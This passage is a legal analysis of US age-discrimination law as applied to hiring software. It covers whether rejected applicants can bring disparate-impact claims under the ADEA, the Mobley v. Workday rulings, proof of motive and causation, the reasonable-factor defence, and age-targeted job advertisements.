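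Scudder answered the apparent problem that *Griggs* posed for the majority by arguing that Duke Power's own workers had brought the case over transfers and promotions, so the Court never had to decide about outside applicants. He added that if *Griggs* had already settled what the ADEA's words meant, it was hard to explain why the Supreme Court took another 34 years to rule on them in *Smith*.

### The argument that applicants can sue too

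Judge David Hamilton, who wrote the main dissent in *Kleber*, read the same text differently. Sections 4(a)(1) and 4(a)(2) both refer to "any individual", and everyone accepts that the phrase includes applicants in section 4(a)(1). The majority gave it a narrower meaning a few words later, in section 4(a)(2). Hamilton argued that if Congress had meant only employees, it could have written "employee", a word it used twice in that section.

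Hamilton also rejected the majority's reading of "or otherwise". He argued that such a phrase can introduce an additional case instead of limiting what came before it. For example, an employer who gives smaller raises to older staff harms their status without taking away any opportunity, and the closing phrase covers that employer. Even if the statute requires harm to the victim's status as an employee, he thought, refusing to hire people harms that status in the most drastic way possible. He listed court opinions that describe people as "denied" some status they never had, such as seaman or conscientious objector.

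He was less troubled by the contrast with neighbouring provisions. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997) the Supreme Court unanimously held that "employees" in Title VII's retaliation section included former employees, although other provisions were more explicit. Explicit wording in one provision shows that Congress could be explicit, but it doesn't show that Congress meant something narrower where its wording was less precise. The federal court for the Northern District of California had already sided with the applicants in *Rabin et al v. PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2017), a suit by older people who had sought work at the accounting firm. That court cited the next paragraph of the Act, on cutting the wages of "any employee", as evidence that Congress used the narrower word when it meant the narrower group.

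The facts of *Griggs* are the dissent's best evidence, and they are hard to reconcile with the majority's view that the case concerned only existing employees. The trial court had defined the plaintiff class to include Black people who might seek work at the plant in future. Duke Power's diploma rule applied to new hires in every department except the lowest-paid one, and on the day Title VII took effect the company added two aptitude tests for new employees. The Supreme Court said the issue concerned conditions of "employment in or transfer to jobs", and wrote that employers must take account of the "posture and condition" of the job-seeker. After the case returned to the trial court, the judge barred the company from using the tests for either hiring or promotion.

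Hamilton also offered an explanation for the 34-year gap. For more than two decades after *Griggs*, the appeals courts uniformly allowed disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, so the Supreme Court had no conflict to resolve. A conflict arose only after 1993, when the Court remarked in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* that it had never decided whether the ADEA allows such claims.

The 1972 amendment was a small part of a long bill intended mainly to strengthen the EEOC. The conference report to the Senate described the added words as "merely declaratory of present laws". Employers' groups had fought hard over *Griggs*, and Hamilton found it unbelievable that they would have let Congress extend *Griggs* to every job applicant in the country without protest.

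The position of the words "or applicants for employment" also casts doubt on *Kleber*. Congress added them near the beginning of the Title VII sentence, after "his employees", and left "status as an employee" at the end unchanged. Rejected applicants regularly bring disparate-impact claims under that sentence, so the closing phrase does not bar them from suing under Title VII, and it would be odd if the same phrase barred them under the ADEA. A defender of *Kleber* could rely instead on the opening words and argue that an employer who screens outsiders is not classifying "his employees". Hamilton replied that an employer who sets a maximum level of experience for a post is classifying its employees. That reply fits CareFusion's job description well, but it is weaker for a program that grades incoming résumés from A to D, because the program sorts only applicants.

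In a separate dissent, Judge Frank Easterbrook thought that neither side had a satisfactory reading. In his view, the majority could not explain why "individual" changed meaning between adjacent paragraphs. But if the word includes applicants in both, section 4(a)(2) makes section 4(a)(1) nearly redundant. He refused to settle the question by asking what Congress had hoped to achieve. He would have followed *Griggs*, which treated identical words as covering applicants, and left it to the Supreme Court to decide whether that had been careless.

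Hamilton looked to the Act's purpose. When Congress passed the Act, it declared a particular concern for older workers trying to regain employment after losing a job, nearly all of whom are outside applicants. The 1965 Labor Department report that led to the Act, known as the Wirtz Report, covered hiring at length, including formal employment standards that kept qualified older people out. The majority accepted that history but held that it could not override statutory text they considered plain.

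The majority's reading also produces an awkward result. If Kleber and a CareFusion employee, both lawyers in their fifties, sought the post and both exceeded the seven-year cap, the employee could challenge the cap as a disparate-impact violation but Kleber could not. Hamilton asked what would happen to someone whom the company had recently laid off, or who worked beside its staff through a temporary agency. He also imagined an employer that required skill with Twitter, Instagram and Snapchat for an entry-level fast-food job. If it filled the job only from outside, no older applicant could challenge the requirement without proving intent to discriminate.

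CareFusion responded that a line drawn by Congress binds judges even if Congress drew it "for no good reason". One possible reason for the line is that employers would otherwise face many more claims, since outsiders apply in far greater numbers than insiders and many sensible hiring criteria correlate with age. But Congress accepted the same burden for race and sex under Title VII, and the ADEA already gives employers an easier defence. The text alone seems almost evenly balanced, with the union provision helping employers and "any individual" helping applicants. *Griggs* should then tip the balance towards applicants, but two full appeals courts have ruled against them by comfortable margins.

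### The March 2026 ruling in *Mobley*

Seventh and Eleventh Circuit decisions do not bind courts in California, where Derek Mobley and other applicants are suing Workday. In January 2026 Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to dismiss their disparate-impact age claims. HR Dive, a human resources trade site, reported that the company relied on the Act's plain language and on *Villarreal* and *Kleber*, both of which the Supreme Court had declined to review.

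Workday also argued that *Rabin* was no longer good law because it had depended on deference to the EEOC. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that judges must now find a statute's "single, best meaning" themselves. Workday added that Congress had considered bills to bring applicants within section 4(a)(2) but had never passed one, which suggested that the section did not already cover them.

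AARP (2026), the advocacy group for Americans over 50, filed a brief supporting the applicants. Its foundation helped represent the plaintiffs in both *Rabin* and *Kleber*, so it isn't neutral, but its answer on *Loper Bright* was strong. The *Rabin* court first concluded from the statute, "read in light of Griggs and Smith", that applicants could sue, and only then noted that deference would lead to the same result. The Supreme Court also said in *Loper Bright* that it was not reopening earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*. This matters for *Smith* too, because Scalia's deciding vote rested on deference.

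AARP was less consistent in its use of evidence from Congress. It correctly argued that failed bills reveal little about a law that an earlier Congress passed. But it also quoted Representative Sylvia Garcia, who is sponsoring an amendment, as saying in 2025 that the 1967 Act was meant to protect job seekers. By AARP's reasoning, her statement deserves no more weight than the failed bills.

On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the applicants could bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. According to HR Dive (2026), she noted that the Supreme Court had rejected arguments like Workday's about unsuccessful amendments. She found that *Rabin* had not depended on deference, so *Loper Bright* did not disturb it. She also held that the EEOC's long-standing view was persuasive under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a weaker doctrine than *Chevron* that *Loper Bright* left in place. Under *Skidmore*,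 a judge weighs an agency's interpretation by the care behind it, its consistency over time and the quality of its reasoning, and may reject it.

The consistency part of that test favours applicants. The Labor Department enforced the ADEA before the EEOC did, and AARP points out that in 1968, months after the Act became law, the department declared that pre-employment tests must be "reasonably necessary" for the specific work. In *Smith*, however, Justice O'Connor read the agency's rules on applicants as describing a defence to claims of intentional discrimination. On that reading, they don't show that the agency thought applicants could sue over neutral screening rules. Her view attracted only three votes, but a court that found the issue close might return to it.

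The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the ruling unsurprising and most of Workday's arguments poor. That seems fair for the arguments about the failed bills and *Loper Bright*, but it underrates the textual argument, which persuaded 16 of the 23 judges who sat in *Villarreal* and *Kleber*. The ruling is also narrower than some headlines suggested. Lin decided that the law allows the claim, assuming the applicants' allegations were true. She did not find that Workday's tools reject older people more often, and the company denies that they do.

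Workday wanted the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and eight other western states, to review the point immediately. A party must normally wait until a case ends to appeal. Federal law makes an exception if the trial judge certifies that an order involves a controlling and seriously disputed question of law, and that an immediate appeal may end the case sooner. Workday filed its request on 27 March. The applicants filed an amended complaint the same day, but Workday argued that an appeal was still needed (Mealey's, *Workday*, 2026).

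Lin refused in July to allow an immediate appeal. According to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026), she reasoned that an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation" because she had already provisionally certified the collective, the parties were exchanging evidence and the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint. The case also included claims about race, sex and disability, which a Ninth Circuit ruling on the ADEA would have left standing. The refusal therefore reflects the state of the lawsuit and is not a second ruling in applicants' favor on section 4(a)(2). As a result, the parties may spend years and a great deal of money on a claim that an appeals court could later throw out.

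### Whether an EEOC regulation could settle it

The ADEA lets the EEOC issue binding regulations, and the agency could try to use that power to settle the dispute. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), from a law firm that defends employers, notes that *Loper Bright* left express delegations of this kind largely intact. AARP goes further and argues that this power is a reason for courts to seek the agency's help in interpreting section 4(a)(2).

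Even so, a regulation would probably not decide who can sue. *Loper Bright* lets agencies fill in details where Congress has delegated that choice to them, but judges still decide how far the delegation extends. Whether "any individual" includes an applicant looks like a question about the meaning of the Act, and a general power to make rules does not obviously give the EEOC authority to answer it. A regulation would help applicants even less in the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits. Both courts found the text clear, and even under *Chevron* courts did not defer to an agency's reading that conflicted with clear text. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the EEOC's view eight years before *Loper Bright*.

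The agency's power matters more for the defence that a practice rested on a reasonable factor other than age, because "reasonable" is flexible enough to leave the agency something to decide. A regulation explaining when it is reasonable to score applicants by length of career could therefore have a significant effect, but only in jurisdictions where applicants' claims can reach that defence.

Applicants also can't assume that a new regulation would favour them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe a September 2025 memorandum in which the EEOC told its staff to close all investigations of disparate-impact claims. The memorandum concerns enforcement and does not by itself change how the agency reads section 4(a)(2). But if the EEOC did reverse its reading, applicants could no longer argue that it had held the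 same view for half a century, and the support Lin drew from *Skidmore* would weaken.

### Where an applicant can sue

Whether an outside applicant can challenge a neutral screening rule depends on the court. An applicant who can prove that an employer rejected her because of her age can sue anywhere in the country. An employee who wants a promotion or transfer can challenge a neutral rule anywhere, including in the Seventh Circuit, where the *Kleber* majority expressly preserved that right.

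In Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin, Alabama, Florida and Georgia, federal trial judges must follow *Kleber* or *Villarreal* and dismiss a rejected applicant's disparate-impact claim under the federal age discrimination statute. To sue under that statute, a 58-year-old in Chicago who is excluded by a seven-year cap on experience has to show that the employer chose the cap because of age. Applicants in some of these states may have a claim under state law instead.

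In the Northern District of California, *Rabin* and Judge Lin's ruling both favour applicants. Neither binds other judges, even in that district, so another judge could side with Workday.

Elsewhere, applicants can cite older case law. Hamilton's dissent lists appeals court decisions from the Second, Sixth, Eighth and Tenth Circuits, issued between 1980 and 1993, that allowed disparate-impact age claims by people seeking to be hired or rehired. The Supreme Court cited two of them with approval in *Smith*. An employer would answer that nobody made the "status as an employee" argument then. Hamilton himself notes that even the Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, had not thought of it when it filed its brief in *Smith* in 2004.

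Applicants who sue a vendor instead of an employer can sometimes sue in a different court. Workday has its headquarters in California, and the collective that Lin provisionally certified is nationwide, so a Florida applicant whose claim against a Florida employer would fail under *Villarreal* can pursue a disparate-impact claim over the same rejection as a member of the *Mobley* collective. More than 15,000 people had joined by 10 November 2026, when Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If she does, or if the Ninth Circuit eventually adopts the reading in *Kleber*, applicants in Florida and Illinois will no longer be able to avoid their own circuits' rulings this way.

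## What must be proved, and what excuses an employer

Any applicant can sue under the ADEA for intentional discrimination, including one in Chicago or Miami who cannot bring a disparate-impact claim. She has to prove that age motivated the decision and changed the outcome. Hiring software makes the effect on the outcome easier to prove, because anyone with access can rerun the same application with a date that indicates a different age, but it makes motive harder to prove, because often nobody chose the rule that rejected her.

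### When a proxy counts as age

Hazen Paper fired its technical director, Walter Biggins, in 1986, when he was 62 and apparently a few weeks short of the ten years' service that would have secured his pension. The owners said they fired him for doing business with competitors. A jury found for Biggins under both the ADEA and the federal pension law. The appeals court upheld the age verdict, relying heavily on evidence that the company had fired him to keep him from qualifying for his pension.

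In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside and sent the case back. A claimant alleging disparate treatment must show that age "actually motivated" the decision, and pension status is distinct from age, though the two are usually correlated. A person under 40 may have spent a whole career at one firm while a colleague of 60 joined last year, so an employer can consider years of service and ignore age. Justice O'Connor tied this to Congress's aim of stopping employers from assuming that productivity and competence decline with age. An employer who fires someone because his pension is about to vest may break pension law, but is acting on an accurate fact about him rather than on that assumption.

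Before *Hazen Paper*, two appeals courts had found age discrimination where an employer fired an older worker to save on a pension or a seniority-based salary. *Age Proxy Doctrine*, a law review note, describes the ruling as narrowing that line of cases. But the Court left open the possibility that an employer discriminates by age if it targets people with a particular pension status because it assumes they are older.

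The employer's reason for using a factor matters more than how closely the factor tracks age. R.J. Reynolds's contractor followed instructions that favoured recent graduates, which could well support an inference that somebody wanted young recruits. CareFusion's seven-year cap on legal experience is harder to attack this way, because an employer can also use experience to judge a lawyer's skills and likely salary. No court decided why CareFusion had chosen seven years, because Kleber had dropped his claim of intentional discrimination.

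### Proving that age changed the outcome

Jack Gross was 54 when FBL, an insurance group, moved him to a new position and gave many of his responsibilities to a former subordinate in her early forties. His pay stayed the same, but he considered the move a demotion, and a jury awarded him $46,945 in lost compensation, according to Proskauer's *Gross v. FBL Fin. Servs., Inc* (2009). The trial judge had told the jurors to find for Gross if age played a part in the reassignment, unless FBL proved that it would have made the same decision regardless of his age.

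The Supreme Court held, five to four, in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009) that this instruction was wrong. An ADEA claimant must prove that age was the "but-for" cause, meaning that the employer would not have acted as it did if not for age. The burden of proof never shifts to the employer. Under Title VII, a claimant can establish a violation by showing that race or sex was one motivating factor, but Congress added that rule to Title VII in 1991 and did not add it to the ADEA.

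A but-for cause doesn't have to be the only cause. If an employer rejects 57-year-olds without a degree but interviews 30-year-olds without one, age and the missing degree both explain the rejections, and the older applicants can still win.

When a manager made the decision, jurors have to imagine what he would have done with a younger candidate, but with software they may be able to calculate the outcome. Suppose a tool passes applicants who score 60 or more and takes off six points for a degree dated 1990. An applicant who scored 57 would have had 63 with a recent date, so she missed the interview because of the date. Another applicant with the same degree date scored 41 and would have failed either way. The tool penalised both equally, but only the first can show that the penalty made a difference. In a collective of thousands, many members might be in the second applicant's position.

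One rerun is not enough if scores vary between runs, and any rerun requires the vendor to have kept the version of the tool that rejected the applicant. A rerun proves only that the graduation date mattered. It leaves open whether relying on the date counts as relying on age, which is the question from *Hazen Paper*.

Gross had lost duties to someone who was also over 40. That did not defeat his claim, because of an earlier case brought by James O'Connor, whom a North Carolina vending machine supplier had fired after 12 years. O'Connor's supervisor had told him in front of others that he was "too old". The lower courts threw out his suit because his replacement was 40 and so also protected by the ADEA.

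The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts in *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers* (1996). Justice Scalia wrote that the Act forbids discrimination because of age, so it does not matter whether the replacement was also 40 or older. He reasoned that a "substantially younger" replacement is better evidence of bias than one who is merely under 40. He did not say how many years younger that means, but *Court Bolsters Law Against Age Discrimination*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported his comment that replacing a 68-year-old with a 65-year-old would probably not suggest bias.

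A 62-year-old rejected by a screening tool can compare herself with a 45-year-old who passed. The employer can't defend itself by showing that many of the people it hires are over 40, and an auditor who only compares everyone over 40 with everyone under 40 may miss the discrimination she alleges.

### An age limit written into the software

The clearest case so far involved iTutorGroup, three related companies that sold English lessons to students in China and hired tutors in the United States to teach from home. The EEOC sued them in May 2022, alleging that they had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that more than 200 qualified applicants had lost work as a result (EEOC, 2023).

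According to HR Dive, the agency alleged in its complaint that the software immediately rejected an applicant who gave her real birth date. About a day later she submitted the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. If this happened as alleged, she had shown but-for cause without needing an expert.

Seyfarth points out that, by the EEOC's own account, the software in this case only asked for a date of birth and applied a cut-off, which makes it a simple knockout question. Many reports nonetheless called this the EEOC's first case about discrimination by artificial intelligence.

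The companies denied all the allegations and argued that tutors were independent contractors, whom the ADEA does not protect. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the parties planned to gather evidence on that issue first and on the rejected applications afterwards, but they settled before reaching the applications. The companies agreed to pay the rejected applicants $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 each if all of them share it.

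The *Consent Decree* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York contains no admission of wrongdoing, and the parties agreed that the judge need not make any findings. It forbids the companies to ask tutors for a date of birth before offering them a job, but they may ask whether an applicant is over 18. The companies had stopped hiring in the United States by the time they settled. If they start again, they must interview the people whom the software allegedly rejected because of age.

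If the EEOC had proved its allegations, the companies would have had little room to dispute motive, because someone has to type an age limit into a program. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, before the case reached the Supreme Court, the Fifth Circuit described reliance on an openly discriminatory policy as one way of proving disparate treatment. The EEOC regulation on reasonable factors other than age, 29 C.F.R. 1625.7, rules out that defence whenever an employer uses age itself as the limit.

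The main defence left is that age is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that an age limit is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. If an employer relies on public safety, the EEOC's rules also require it to prove that no acceptable alternative would serve that purpose equally well with less discriminatory impact.

Employers still litigate this defence. The EEOC is suing Yale New Haven Hospital over a policy that makes doctors over 70 take eye and neuropsychological tests to obtain or renew the right to treat patients there. A federal court in Connecticut has refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (2026). A hospital can at least argue about patient safety, but it is hard to see what a company selling English lessons would argue.

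So a claim against a coded age limit should succeed if the applicant finds out in time and the ADEA covers the job. A claim against a coded limit on graduation year should also succeed if she can show that somebody picked the year to keep older people out. The code will contain only the year, so she needs a message, an instruction or a witness to show why it was picked.

### A learned penalty for an early graduation year

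A vendor might train a model on an employer's past decisions, and the model might learn to take points off for an early graduation date, a penalty that neither company chose or checked for. An applicant who gets access to the tool can show that she lost the interview because of the date. But under *Hazen Paper*, the question is whether age motivated the employer, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. EEOC* (2008) that the claimant must prove that motive. Her claim probably fails, because an employer that has never seen the penalty did not assume that early graduates are old and act on that assumption.

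A disparate treatment claim over graduation dates isn't hopeless, though, because a graduation date differs from years of service. An employer can learn something besides age from an employee's years of service, which is why the Court could call age and years of service "analytically distinct". If a model already has an applicant's degree, skills and job history, the date of the degree adds little beyond her approximate age. Marking her down for it also comes close to what Justice O'Connor described as the essence of age discrimination, since her score then depends on how people of her generation have fared. The obstacle is that the Court defined disparate treatment by the decision-maker's reasons, and a numerical weight does not have reasons in the way that a manager does.

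She could also argue that the penalty came from the employer's recruiters. If they used to mark older applicants down because of their age, their motive produced the data that led to the penalty. This seems the better argument, but she would have to prove what various recruiters had in mind, perhaps years ago, when they rejected other people. No court appears to have accepted either argument yet.

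### A vendor that knows about the gap

Suppose the vendor's tests show that its tool passes 45% of applicants under 40 and 30% of those over 55, and the vendor keeps selling it unchanged.

Knowing that a practice disadvantages a group is different from intending it to. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a state hiring preference for veterans that mostly benefited men, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, and no ruling under the ADEA seems to deal with a vendor in this position, but the "actually motivated" test sounds much the same. A vendor that keeps a profitable product on the market despite an age gap is acting in spite of the gap, so on these facts alone the claim of intentional discrimination probably fails.

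The vendor's own tests could change that. A difference in pass rates among real applicants might reflect differences in their skills, and the vendor may honestly believe it does. But if the vendor changed only the graduation date on otherwise identical résumés and saw the scores fall, it knows that older applicants are losing interviews because of the date itself. It could remove the date at almost no cost, and it can't easily explain why it hasn't. *Hazen Paper* accepts that indirect evidence may well be enough where the claimant also shows that the employer's explanation is "unworthy of credence". A jury could disbelieve a vendor that says its tool considers only qualifications when a test result in its files shows otherwise. A sales presentation promising clients a younger workforce would help the applicant more than any test.

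The files could also double the award by helping to prove that the violation was wilful, meaning that the employer knew the Act prohibited its conduct or showed reckless disregard for whether it did. *Hazen Paper* confirmed that this standard covers concealed and informal age bias as well as written policies. The claimant does not have to show that the conduct was outrageous or that age was the predominant factor. An employer that made an honest, non-reckless mistake about what the Act allows does not pay the extra damages.

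All this assumes that the ADEA covers the vendor, which vendors dispute. The applicants suing Workday have already had a claim of intentional discrimination dismissed. Limiting rejected applicants to such claims would also give vendors a bad incentive, because a vendor that never tests for an age gap leaves applicants with less evidence. Where applicants can bring disparate-impact claims, vendors have a reason to test.

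### Naming the practice that causes the gap

In a court that allows applicants' disparate-impact claims, the applicant must identify a specific practice and show that it causes the difference between age groups, but need not prove a discriminatory motive. The U.S. Supreme Court (2005) ruled against the police officers in *Smith v. City of Jackson* partly because they had challenged the pay plan as a whole, without identifying any particular requirement within it that produced the effect.

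The claim in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) was better prepared, and it concerned a scoring system. Knolls designed prototype reactors for the US Navy and had to cut about thirty jobs. Its managers scored their staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills, added points for years of service, and used the totals to decide whom to lay off. They were instructed to base the flexibility score partly on whether the employee was "retrainable".

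Knolls laid off 31 people, 30 of whom were at least 40 years old. Its managers had scored 245 people, 179 of them 40 or over, so about 23 of the 31 would be expected to come from that group if the layoffs were unrelated to age. The workers' statistician put the odds of a result this skewed arising by chance at 1 in 1,260 for this pool, and at 1 in 348,000 when he counted all 2,063 salaried staff. He also found that the scores for flexibility and critical skills, where managers had the most discretion, were the most strongly statistically associated with the outcome. The jury found for the workers on disparate impact but not on intentional discrimination.

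The scores at Knolls were on paper under separate headings, but an applicant challenging hiring software may have to separate the effects of a parser, a ranking model and a cut-off that came from different vendors. Since 1991 Title VII has let claimants treat a whole decision process as one practice if they show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. Congress did not add that provision to the ADEA, where the older and stricter rule from *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989) still applies. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Meacham* that naming a specific practice "is not a trivial burden", and thought the requirement would discourage weak suits.

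An applicant who can say only that "the algorithm" rejects older people therefore risks failing to identify a specific enough practice. She could fairly reply that a single program applying the same cut-off to everyone is much more specific than a city's pay plan. But naming one feature of the program would be safer, and she can usually find one only after the court orders the vendor to hand over the tool or its records.

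### Whether a penalty for long careers is reasonable

An insurer might hire claims analysts through a tool that subtracts a point for each year of work experience beyond ten. Recruiters see the applicants who score at least 70. Over a year, 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people aged 40 or over apply. The tool passes 300 of the younger group (30%) and 120 of the older group (12%).

The applicants' expert reruns all 2,000 applications without the deduction, and 310 of the younger group and 250 of the older group pass. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 6, so the deduction accounts for about two-thirds of it. The applicants have identified a practice and measured its effect. They don't need to explain the remaining 6 points.

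The insurer now has the burden of proof. *Meacham* held that the employer must persuade the judge or jury that its factor was reasonable, and that producing some evidence is not enough. Pointing out that career length is not age does not help the insurer, because disparate-impact cases assume that the employer used a factor other than age. The dispute is over whether using it was reasonable.

The EEOC wrote its current test after *Smith* and *Meacham*. The version it proposed in 2010 used the viewpoint of "a reasonable employer", according to the EEOC's *Disparate Impact and Reasonable Factors Other Than Age*. The final rule uses that of "a prudent employer mindful of its responsibilities under the ADEA". The employer must show that it reasonably designed the practice to achieve a legitimate business purpose and administered it in a way that reasonably achieves that purpose. Whether the employer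 meets this test depends on what it knew or should have known. An insurer that never asked its vendor what goes into the score will probably have a weak defense.

Suppose the insurer says that analysts with long careers get bored and leave. The first consideration that 1625.7(e) lists for weighing such an explanation is how closely the factor relates to the stated purpose. If the insurer's records show that analysts with twenty years' experience leave twice as fast as those with five, the deduction is connected to a real problem. If the model merely copied recruiters who disliked long résumés, the deduction reflects their preferences and gives the insurer no evidence about departures.

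Under the regulation, it also matters whether the employer defined the factor accurately and applied it fairly, and whether it told managers how to use it. The tool counts every year of work. A 50-year-old former teacher with three years in insurance loses seventeen points if she has worked for 27 years in all, though nothing about her suggests that she would find the job dull. Counting only years in claims work would match the insurer's explanation much better.

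Limits on managers' subjective judgement count in the employer's favour, particularly for qualities that attract age stereotypes. Software helps here because it applies one rule to everyone, whereas the managers at Knolls each decided for themselves who was flexible. It helps less if the model learned its rule from subjective decisions.

The next question is whether the insurer assessed the effect on older applicants. The expert's rerun was simple, and the insurer or its vendor could have done it before anyone applied. A company can show the jury that it checked or, if it did not, will have to explain why.

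The last factors are how severe the harm was, how many people it affected, and what the employer did to reduce it, given the burden of doing so. The deduction kept 130 older applicants out of the recruiters' view in one year. The insurer could have capped the deduction, or dropped it and asked applicants about their plans at interview.

No single consideration is necessary, and none establishes the defence by itself. The insurer should lose if it had no data on departures, did not test the tool and counted irrelevant jobs. If it had good data on departures, counted only claims work, tested the tool and then halved the deduction, it would have a strong defence, even though older applicants would still pass less often. It would need to be careful about giving cost as its reason, because the regulation forbids employers to treat people differently based on the average cost of employing older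 workers as a group, except in certain benefit plans.

The EEOC could rewrite these considerations but does not seem to be planning to. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) covers the ten items on the agency's July 2026 agenda, and this regulation is not among them.

### What Title VII would add

If the insurer's deduction had fallen more heavily on Black applicants than on white ones, the same evidence would meet a stricter law.

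| Step | Title VII | ADEA |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the practice | A specific practice, or the whole process if its parts cannot be separated | A specific practice |
| The employer's justification | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | A reasonable factor other than age |
| Who must prove the justification | The employer | The employer |
| A less discriminatory alternative | The claimant wins if the employer refuses to adopt one | Not a separate ground for winning |

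The last row matters most for software. Developers can often train several models that predict about equally well but treat demographic groups differently. Even after the employer has proved business necessity, a Title VII claimant can win by showing that a less discriminatory one would have served the employer's needs and that the employer refused to use it.

The justices in *Meacham* concluded that the search for a better alternative has no place under the ADEA. A reasonable factor is enough to avoid liability, so a plaintiff would usually gain nothing by showing that a better one existed. The city of Jackson had won on the same ground. It wanted to bring junior officers' pay into line with pay in nearby towns, and it did not have to show that no other plan would have achieved this.

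If the insurer has solid evidence on departures, and the applicants' expert builds a model that predicts them just as well and passes 60 more older people a year, the insurer can still keep its own model. The expert's work is useful to the applicants because, under the regulation, reasonableness depends partly on what the employer did to reduce the harm and how burdensome doing more would have been. But a jury that finds the existing deduction reasonable must find for the insurer.

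## Job advertisements shown only to younger people

Every claim described so far starts with an application. The programs that decide who sees a job advertisement can exclude an older person before she can apply, and if she never hears about the job, she has no rejection to challenge. The ADEA has a separate rule on job notices, but Congress wrote it in 1967, when an employer who advertised in a newspaper could not choose which readers saw the advertisement.

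### The ban on age preferences in job notices

Section 4(e) forbids employers, unions and employment agencies from publishing a job notice "indicating any preference, limitation, specification, or discrimination, based on age", or causing someone else to publish one. The EEOC's regulation, 29 C.F.R. 1625.4 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), gives examples of wording that breaks this rule unless one of the Act's exceptions applies, including "age 25 to 35", "young" and "recent college graduate". A notice may ask applicants their age, but such requests get close scrutiny because they may discourage older people from applying (FindLaw, *Help wanted notices or advertisements*).

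The rule protects only older people. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that employers may favour older workers over younger ones, and the EEOC then changed its regulation to match, according to a letter from the agency. An employer may now advertise for retirees or for people over 60.

None of these examples covers an advertisement that reads "financial analysts wanted" and is shown only to people aged 25 to 36. An employer would argue that the advertisement indicates no age preference because no reader could find one in it, and that the regulation concerns "terms and phrases". A plaintiff could reply that the employer did specify an age limit in the advertisement's settings, and that Facebook would show some of the targeting criteria to any user who clicked "why am I seeing this ad?".

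This reply has some support in older practice. Newspapers used to print job advertisements in separate columns for men and women, and the EEOC treated an employer's choice of column as an expression of preference even if the wording was neutral. But everybody could read the column headings, whereas people excluded by an age setting never see the advertisement. No appeals court appears to have decided whether section 4(e) covers the choice of audience.

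### Employers that chose an age range

In December 2017 ProPublica and the *New York Times* reported that dozens of large employers, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs, Target and Facebook itself, had placed recruitment advertisements on Facebook that were limited to particular age groups. Verizon had sought financial analysts aged 25 to 36. The evidence came partly from readers who had installed a browser tool that collected the advertisements they saw. Advertisements gathered this way can prove that the practice existed but not how common it was. In ProPublica's *These Are the Job Ads You Can't See on Facebook*, some employers replied that the advertisements did not represent their wider recruitment, and others called the age targeting a mistake and promised to stop.

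According to AdExchanger, Facebook executive Goldman defended age targeting by comparing it to buying a billboard in a college town or a page in a magazine for teenagers. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a 60-year-old can also see the billboard. Facebook's better argument was that an employer might run a separate advertisement for each age group, so that the campaign left nobody out. But section 4(e) applies to "any notice or advertisement", so if it covers audience settings at all, a balanced campaign may not excuse an age limit on one of its advertisements.

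On the day of the report, the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and three older job seekers sued T-Mobile, Amazon and the Cox companies in federal court in California. Their complaint (Justia, *Bradley et al v. T-Mobile US, Inc. et al*, 2017) also named a proposed class of hundreds of unidentified employers as defendants. Law Street Media's *Court Grants Leave to Amend Job Ad Discrimination Suit* gives the ages the ads allegedly targeted as 18 to 38 for T-Mobile and 18 to 54 for Amazon, while MediaPost's *Job Seekers Settle Battle With Amazon And T-Mobile Over Age-Targeted Facebook Ads* gives 18 to 54 for T-Mobile and 18 to 55 for Amazon.

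Top Class Actions reported that Amazon argued it made its jobs available to people of every age on public websites, such as its own careers page. Judge Beth Labson Freeman also had doubts about the case. At a hearing in April 2019, she found it peculiar that the union had not sued Facebook, according to Claims Journal (2019).

The judge dismissed the complaint in March 2020 because it did not show that the people suing had been harmed. She recognised, however, that they could hardly name the jobs they had missed when the defendants had allegedly kept the advertisements from them. According to MediaPost's *Amazon, T-Mobile Defeat Claims Based On Age-Targeted Ads*, she ordered T-Mobile and Amazon to hand over every age-targeted job advertisement sent to Facebook users in California between December 2016 and December 2017, and let the plaintiffs try again.

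The plaintiffs filed a new complaint in June. The companies replied that it rested on "an implausible series of assumptions", according to Law360's *Bradley et al v. T-Mobile US, Inc. et al*. The parties settled in January 2021 without disclosing the terms, so no court decided whether the targeting broke the law.

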